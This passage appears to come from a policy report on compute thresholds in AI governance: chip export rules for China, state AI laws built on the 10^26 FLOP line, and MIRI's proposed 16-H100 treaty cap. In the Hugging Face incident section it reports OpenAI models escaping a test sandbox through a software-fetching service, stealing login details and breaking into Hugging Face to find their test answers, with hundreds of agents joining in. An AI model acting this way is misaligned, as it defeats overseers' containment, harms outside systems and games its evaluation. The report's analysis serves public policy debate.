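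660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285

That puts the gaming card 10% above the line, but its rated speed is higher than its usual speed in training. The RTX 4090 reaches the rated speed only if it keeps its running totals in 16-bit numbers. Training normally needs 32-bit totals, which halve the speed of Nvidia's gaming cards but don't slow its datacentre chips. At half speed, the RTX 4090 would have a TPP of about 2,640.

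The 2023 rule also does not factor in the slow links between gaming cards. But the earlier rule, which did limit link speed, failed: DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, whose links had been slowed to comply with it.

### Chips for games and chips for datacentres

A datacentre chip can also need a licence with a TPP as low as 1,600 if it packs that performance into a small area of silicon. Chips that their maker neither designs nor markets for datacentres are exempt from this stricter test and only need a TPP below 4,800 to avoid the licence requirement.

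Under these rules, Nvidia's L4, a small datacentre card with a TPP of about 1,940, needs a licence, but the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card built on the same silicon design, does not, even though its TPP is higher, at about 2,560.

The rule was less strict for gaming cards with a performance score of 4,800 or more than for datacentre chips. An exporter could notify the US government before shipping the cards to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a full licence. Nvidia still withdrew the RTX 4090 from mainland China and designed a slower version.

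### Nvidia's versions for China

| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | about 4,710 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D in December 2023, with 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090. The next-generation version, the RTX 5090 D, has all the graphics cores of the RTX 5090, so it runs games about as well, but it is 29% slower at AI arithmetic.

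Both cards run a finished model nearly as well as the originals because they have the same memory. The 4,800 threshold therefore made almost no difference to anyone in China who wanted to use a released model at home.

In spring 2025 the US government added a limit on memory speed, reportedly 1,400 GB/s, which the RTX 5090 D exceeded. That August Nvidia replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has less memory and runs it more slowly. Having less memory reduces the largest model that fits on the card from about 40 billion parameters to about 28 billion.

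Nvidia also designed two AI chips solely for China, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it is poor at training models but good at running them. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D, which belongs to the same family of chips as the RTX 5090, to stay within the American limits. Several Chinese companies planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips until China's internet regulator told them to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*.

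The United States relaxed its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s, including Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The US government takes a 25% fee. Under the rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's shipments to American customers, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. By March the government had approved the first H200 licence, and two senior Democrats in Congress warned that it endangered national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

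A Chinese company may therefore get a licence for a chip with more than twice the TPP of an RTX 5090, while Nvidia slowed its gaming cards for Chinese shops to keep their TPP below 4,800. This makes some sense, because officials know who is buying under a licence and can attach conditions, but they can't do this for a card that anyone can buy in a shop.

### Why the rules missed rented chips

Export rules apply when hardware crosses a border or changes hands. Since November 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a site in another country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a company that can't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip "can still rent time on one", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If a Malaysian company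 buys the chips and rents them out, its Chinese customer can send data and programs over the internet and get a trained model back without receiving any hardware.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published a rule against this on 16 November 2026. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen that happen before.

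The rule took effect on 19 November and still controls the supply of chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

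Data centres must find out who owns their customers, including indirect owners. A centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving these customers. Otherwise it may be unable to get more chips. A centre that goes above the limit later also needs a licence, even if its chips arrived long before. Officials decide case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

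The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.

### How much computing power stays below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, which gives:

12 million ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

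The same limit corresponds to about 1,800 RTX 5090s, or at most about 330 B300s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s was 2.7 times the limit. But 758 H100s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips could train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. In nine months they could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is nearly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and about an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

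The limit therefore keeps a company from training a frontier model without a licence, but not from training a model that would have been among the best in 2024. Better training methods will change this more than faster chips will, because the limit is on performance rather than the number of chips. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, 758 H100s could train a model as good as Grok 4 after about two and a half years. If it falls threefold a year, they could do so after about four years.

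### What Nvidia told its customers

The Remote Access Security Act would give the US government more direct control over access to cloud services. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not yet considered it. Nvidia warned customers about the bill in November. According to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026), citing CNBC, Nvidia said the bill could expose the company, its customers and its distributors to significant legal risks.

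Nvidia also told cloud companies that it would stop selling to any that rented more than half of their GPU capacity to Chinese firms. This limit is a share of each provider's capacity, so it is a poor measure of how much a customer could train. It would let a site with 24,000 B300s rent out half of them, which is at least 36 times the amount the government considers significant. A provider with 500 H100s would exceed Nvidia's limit by renting all of them to Chinese firms, but would still be below the government's.

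By 26 November, chip sellers had gone much further than the law requires. The Korea Daily reports that they told some specialised cloud companies they could not buy Nvidia chips if they rented any computing power to Chinese businesses. Sellers may find it easier to rule out every Chinese customer than to check how much each one uses, especially while Congress is considering stricter rules.

### What the rules can do about dangerous models

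These rules most affect companies and states that need thousands of chips. The bureau says it is worried that such customers could train models for developing weapons of mass destruction or for cyber-espionage. The rules make it harder for a state under an American arms embargo to buy computing power. They probably also slow Chinese developers, since even Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia is much smaller than the largest American one.

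The rules barely affect anyone who needs only a few chips. Eight H100s have about 1% of the TPP that triggers the rental rule, and a single RTX 5090 has less than a thousandth. Hardware on this scale is enough for most biological tools and for fine-tuning a released model. If Byrnes is right that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, slowing a card's arithmetic by 11% or 29% would hardly matter.

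The rules might affect individuals more through the open-weight models of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. If these companies have less computing power, their next models may be weaker or arrive later for users everywhere. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

The rules also depend on where a company has its headquarters rather than on what its model can do. An American company can rent 100,000 chips and train a dangerous model, because the limit for Chinese customers doesn't apply to it. The rules make sense as a way to slow a rival country, but they don't cover the developers most likely to build a dangerous model first.

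### The cost to ordinary buyers

Gamers in China had reason to complain, because Nvidia sold the slower RTX 4090 D for 12,999 yuan, the original price of the full card. Prices of the RTX 4090 also rose sharply in late 2023, as buyers rushed to get one before the rule took effect. Defenders of the limit can reply that most gaming cards were never near 4,800, and that a maker can reduce a card's AI performance with almost no effect on games, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D. The much larger price rises of 2026 came mainly from demand for AI chips and memory, so dropping the export rules would probably not make gaming cards cheap again.

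Students and small laboratories in China have a stronger case against the rule. They use gaming cards for AI because they can't afford anything better, so slower AI arithmetic makes a card worse for their work, and they are hardly the people the rule is meant to stop. Defenders of the rule can reply that a shop can't tell a student from a buyer for a large company, whereas officials can easily check a card's speed. The planned orders for tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds also suggest that large companies want chips from the gaming family for AI.

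This problem will grow if the limit stays at a TPP of 4,800. The RTX 5080, the next card down from the RTX 5090, has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach the limit. With each generation, a limit based on a datacentre chip from 2020 would cover cheaper and more ordinary cards. Raising it would spare buyers of those cards, but would also let the RTX 5090 and faster cards into China without a licence.

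As written, the rental rule is easier on small customers because its limit is far above what a student or start-up normally rents. But sellers refuse to supply anyone with Chinese customers, which removes much of that protection. The Korea Daily reports that sellers are looking for new buyers for chips once meant for data centres with many Chinese clients, which may benefit customers elsewhere. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and on how the government adds up linked sites.

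## The 10^26 line in state law and the proposals to lower it

American export rules depend on who is buying or renting the chips. State AI safety laws apply to developers, mainly based on how much computation goes into a single model. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the same as in President Biden's revoked executive order. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below that threshold.

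### What California counts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, calls a model a "frontier model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. A developer therefore can't escape the law by splitting a large run into two stages that are each below the line. But the definition does not mention trial runs or the compute used to train a teacher model, so a model distilled from a much larger one may stay below the line.

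Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a report on it before release and must not punish employees who warn of dangers. The developer must also tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a framework for managing the risks of their frontier models, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using those models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out by itself. Penalties can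 reach $1 million per violation, the National Law Review reports.

The revenue test exempts start-ups from most of the law's duties. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. But revenue has little to do with danger. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and have only the lighter duties. In the findings of *SB 53*, the legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

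### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models that took over 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered cheaper models distilled from a frontier model, which would have closed the gap that California left. Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed with lawmakers to bring the law closer to California's, with the same $500 million revenue test but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting an incident.

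Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's AI Act sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and has no revenue test. It is also less rigid. A model above the line is presumed to carry "systemic risk", but its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can put a model below the line in the same category if it has similar abilities or a very wide reach. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for a large company is far more than California's $1 million.

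A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore subject to the stricter European duties but is not a frontier model in California.

### Why lawmakers count compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take from the planned number of parameters and amount of text, but can't test the model's abilities until it exists. A law with a compute threshold can therefore apply to planned runs and require precautions during training, which matters if the model might be stolen or escape control before release.

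Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that compute is hard to cut without making the model worse, and that outsiders can check it to some extent, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. They also point out that training costs rise with compute. At the November 2026 median rent, 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $310 million. A developer that can pay this can also pay for safety tests, while a university group or small company never gets near the line and can tell this without legal advice.

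*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state commissioned before SB 53, found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the year before with 22 times as many parameters. The difference in compute was smaller, because Meta trained its model on much more text. By the usual formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the 4 × 10^24 or so that Falcon took.

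Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model with little extra training compute. They can let it reason for longer, give it a search engine or other tools, or fine-tune it on a small amount of very good data. It also isn't obvious how to count the compute for a system made of several models, or for training text that another model wrote. Governments had offered no evidence that risk rises sharply at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Hooker suggested a threshold that changes as the field advances, for example one that always covers the top few per cent of new models, combined with other indicators of risk.

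A moving line would solve the problem of choosing a number, but it would rise if the largest training runs keep growing. A run large enough to produce a dangerous ability would then be above the line one year and below it a few years later, when many more people can afford it.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude measure of risk. They want to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, with tests of each model's abilities then determining which safeguards it needs. SB 53 roughly fits this approach because it mostly requires developers to write and publish documents, which is a small burden if a harmless model is covered by mistake.

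The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses, because nobody is obliged to look at them, and every improvement in training methods adds to their number. Biden's order set the figure of 10^26 in October 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen threefold a year since then, whatever 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2023 now takes about 3 × 10^24, the size of the DeepSeek-V3 run. If it has fallen sixfold a year, it takes about 4 × 10^23, less than was used for Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet on datacentre chips. Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so it is unclear what that ability would have been, but a fixed line clearly stops marking the same level of ability within a few years.

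### Frontier models below the line

Until December 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much compute it took to train most leading models, because developers keep the totals secret from competitors. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. It expected the other major developers to cross that line soon.

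On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took considerably less. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

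McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and the strongest ones could be above the line, since the statement covers only "most" of them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so Anthropic did not get below the line by leaving those out. Vladimir Nesov, replying there, guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while several versions of Claude Opus took less than 10^26. Nesov is an outsider and had to lower an earlier estimate for Opus after McCandlish's announcement.

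Even so, Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence yet that the 10^26 line misses important models, because it comes from a developer that knows its own totals. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under SB 53 because of its largest models, but the framework it has to publish applies only to frontier models, and its smaller models don't count as frontier models. The disclosure also casts doubt on Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, because there will be fewer if other developers use as little compute as Anthropic.

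backslashN saw the news as really bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on where the more dangerous abilities appear. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a model of its level would still take 10^26.

The news changes little for gaming cards. If training one of these Claude models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a single RTX 5090 would need about 22,000 years to do the arithmetic.

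### The Hugging Face incident

SB 53 faced its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to their test.

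The two models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face figures cited in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Many copies of the models were running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own test.

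California's emergency office told lawmakers in August that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that the incident fell outside the rules because they rely on the 10^26 line. The state instead explained that the law requires reports only of a narrow set of incidents, chiefly those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The attack would have gone unreported even if both models had been far above 10^26 FLOP, so lowering the line alone would not have helped. The incident better supports widening the definition of what developers have to report.

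Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, objecting that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 line.

### California's November report

In November 2026 Newsom's administration published recommendations for much stronger rules, which it had prepared with four outside experts. Under the recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set basic standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage from training to release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and have a tested way of shutting their models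 down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

To justify these powers, the summary cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems. It does not propose a new compute threshold. Standards for "all" AI companies would not in principle need one, though a rule that treated a two-person start-up the same as OpenAI would be hard to defend.

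Assembly Bill 1, introduced on 7 December, would lower California's line to 10^25 FLOP and place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the text. The bill would also treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz says that this bill and a stricter companion carry out the November recommendations and in places go further.

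### Other places to draw the line

Anthropic had already proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in June. When it endorsed SB 53 the year before, Anthropic (2025) called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups without customers, which largely escape SB 53. Covered developers would have to hire independent evaluators, and the government would have some way to block or deter the release of a dangerous model.

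The spending limit is high, though. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s costs about $31 million at the November median rent. A company with little revenue could spend $900 million a year, enough for nearly thirty such runs, and still be exempt.

A federal bill would instead set the line at $100 million in training costs. A dollar limit is easier for a legislator to understand than 10^26, but the amount of computing it allows depends on the price of chips. At November's median H100 rent of $3.92 an hour, $100 million buys about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the $2.35 companies were paying for one-year contracts in March, it buys 5.3 × 10^25. Over the long run, chips get cheaper for the same speed, so a fixed sum exempts larger and larger runs, just as better methods are making each run more productive. People could also dispute which expenses count. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure would have been much larger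 if it had included experiments and salaries.

Lawmakers could also base rules on direct tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic suggests that this may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes a requirement based on abilities alongside criteria for a company's value, spending, revenue, staff and compute. Ability tests address people's concerns more directly, but the results come only after training. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test, and compute is still the easiest way to choose.

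A model's error in predicting text is a measure that falls between compute and ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers use it to limit how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that it is an excellent research tool and that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But Kaplan, who led the early work on scaling laws, objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at programming and science. A limit based on it could push developers to shift more effort to that stage. SB 53's count of FLOP does include reinforcement learning.

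### How far the lines are from a gaming card

The table shows what it would take to reach each line, assuming 35% utilisation and no limits from memory or the links between cards. The middle row converts $100 million into compute at the November median rent.

| Line | Used or proposed by | Years on one RTX 5090 | RTX 5090s needed for nine months | Rent on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | European Union, Anthropic, Assembly Bill 1 | 4,300 | 5,800 | $31 million |
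| $100 million (about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP) | Federal bill | 14,000 | 18,000 | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York | 43,000 | 58,000 | $310 million |

No hobbyist will cross any of these lines by accident. The 20,000 volunteers' cards considered earlier could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in nine months, enough to cross the lowest one. But a volunteer project would have neither the revenue nor the spending to be covered by Anthropic's proposal.

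Many developers have far more computing power than a gaming card and are still below every line. Training DeepSeek-V3 took a third of 10^25 FLOP. Training the DNA model Evo 2 took less than a quarter of 10^25, although Biden's separate line of 10^23 for biological models would have covered it. Models that people can run on a gaming card may well be exempt too, and so may those of a Chinese company that stays within the new American limit on rented chips. MIRI's proposed treaty would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, which would stop most of these runs.

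Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta says took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and probably many of the Claude models that McCandlish was describing. This tenfold cut would offset only about two years of algorithmic progress if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 15 months if it falls sixfold. Anthropic recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least annually, which seems about right at these rates. SB 53 provides for yearly advice on its definitions, starting in 2027, but changing the number would require a new law.

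Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports a concern that companies will try to avoid the law by keeping a model slightly below 10^26 FLOP or arranging their business so that revenue stays under $500 million. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this with its models. It announced that it was below the line and asked for a lower one, which a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to do.

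### Who gains from a lower line

McCandlish expects a line of 10^25 FLOP to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. Others have reason to take a company's request for rules seriously when those rules would burden it more than its rivals. But the claim of greater efficiency is also flattering to Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it without training compute totals for each model from several companies.

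OpenAI changed its position more abruptly. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after its models had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet higher cybersecurity standards. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's view that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI reported that such safeguards had caused great cost and delay, and a smaller company would find them harder to pay for.

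Independent experts aren't always easy to separate from the AI companies, because the companies want to hire people who understand these models well enough to write rules for them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put laws like SB 53 into practice, discloses that one of its authors has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

The charge that such rules favour large firms is weakest when the line includes a revenue or spending test, because the duties then fall only on large firms. Mowshowitz makes this point about the December bills, which in his view would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The charge is stronger for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, because it would need the same evaluators and much the same security as the leaders, with far less money to pay for them. Lawmakers could ease the burden by phasing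 in the duties as a company grows, though a dangerous model from a company of that size would be just as dangerous as one from a leader.

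## The proposed treaty limit of 16 H100 chips

MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is part of a plan to stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. MIRI defines superintelligence as an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose that the United States and China lead it and other countries join, but accept that the political will doesn't exist yet. Unlike the state laws, the treaty would also limit how many chips anyone could keep without supervision, to 16 H100s or other chips with the same combined capacity.

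### The limits on training

| Training compute | Rule | Earlier runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | GPT-2, nanochat, the smallest Evo 2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | The largest Evo 2, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4 |

For a run in the middle range, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and they could approve only methods on an official list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could exempt safe uses such as medical technology, so a model like Evo 2 might still get permission.

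A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using these models but can prevent large changes to them.

The limit leaves plenty of room for small changes to existing models. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran as efficiently as in the main training stage. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 50,000 times less compute than the limit allows. The owner of a gaming card could therefore keep running and adapting released models much as before.

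### How 16 chips fit with 10^24 FLOP

Inspectors can't check a training run on chips they don't know about. The draft therefore requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100s and keep it at a site that inspectors can visit. Smaller clusters could stay unsupervised, so they should be too slow for a banned run. MIRI's calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation:

16 × 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

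10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 730 days

MIRI points out that the two-year run needed to reach the ban's threshold would be unprecedented and that somebody might notice it. The same chips would reach the threshold for monitoring, 10^22 FLOP, in about a week.

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. DeepSeek's chips ran at only about 17% of their peak 8-bit speed. At that rate, 16 H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

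The 16-chip limit would offer less protection against further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions, or in about seven months at DeepSeek's efficiency, and neither would be unusually long for a training run.

### The limit in gaming cards

Sixteen H100s equal about 75 RTX 5090s in advertised speed with 16-bit numbers. But the draft treaty adds up chips by TPP, the measure used in American export rules, and TPP counts gaming cards at a speed they don't normally reach in training. The draft also limits total memory to 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s.

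| Measure | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 | RTX 5090s to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 15,824 | 209.5 | about 75 |
| TPP | 253,184 | 6,704 | about 38 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 32 GB | 40 |

A cluster must be registered if it exceeds the limit on either TPP or memory, so the most anyone could keep together unregistered is 37 RTX 5090s. They would cost about $244,000 at Newegg's November price and draw as much power as 17 American homes. At 35% utilisation, they would take about 12 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A single card would take more than four years to perform 10^22 FLOP.

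MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the H100 at 3–10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits the best gaming cards better than typical ones. If the average gaming card performs 40 trillion FLOP/s, as assumed earlier for the world's stock, matching 16 H100s would take about 400 cards.

Cards count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines are faster than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. A volunteer project would therefore form a cluster even over slow home connections, but two neighbours' gaming computers would not. The Pluralis-8B run, which had the combined speed of 40 H100s, would have been over the limit.

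The rule, read literally, might cover a shop with 38 RTX 5090s in stock. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI but adds that other hardware may count if people can effectively repurpose it. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other hardware, and they leave the precise definition to an annex that has not been written. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify such agreements, considers only chips built for AI and leaves to later research whether gaming cards could be used to violate an agreement.

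### Eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggested a lower limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website answers the objection *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* by arguing that slowing a few people's interesting projects with too low a limit is better than everyone dying because the limit was too high. Nine H100s, the smallest number above the limit, cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few hobbyists.

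This argument doesn't justify a limit of eight chips in particular. By the same reasoning, four chips would be safer than eight, and one safer than four. The reasons not to set the limit lower are the cost of enforcement and the inconvenience to ordinary people, which the argument leaves out.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem committed to the limit of 16 H100s. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of the draft treaty on the same website, uses that number, but *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes its figures as best guesses that make the text more concrete. Scher and colleagues mention that governments might later adopt a limit of eight. On MIRI's assumptions, eight H100s would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

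A limit of eight H100s allows far more computing power than a typical home PC has, though it can sound like a rule about home PCs to the many people who know GPUs only as gaming cards. Eight H100s match about 38 RTX 5090s in 16-bit speed, or 19 in total processing performance (TPP). Someone with eight RTX 5090s would have about a fifth of the permitted capacity by 16-bit speed and less than half by TPP.

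The book's online material added to the confusion by comparing the H100 with the ordinary processors in home computers, which it outperforms by tens to thousands of times at AI work. A reader objected that gaming cards were the right comparison, because their owners would reach the limit first. A contributor to the passage partly agreed, but thought both comparisons were useful for judging how much of a burden a treaty would be. The contributor thought that banning the best gaming cards would be tolerable, but that banning laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

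### Why MIRI chose such low numbers

Nobody knows the minimum compute needed to create superintelligence, so MIRI acknowledges that its limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough with the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. The monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a second gamble, because people might use newer, illegal methods in unmonitored runs below it.

MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. This is persuasive if the danger is real, but someone who doubts that superintelligence would be catastrophic, or that current methods lead to it, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of stopping.

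The main evidence for the limit is that models trained with somewhat more compute had done no great harm. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times the compute the limit allows, and in August 2025 Scher and colleagues considered it close to the best models. They set the ban below that level partly because methods could improve before the treaty came into force, which MIRI expected to take a year or two.

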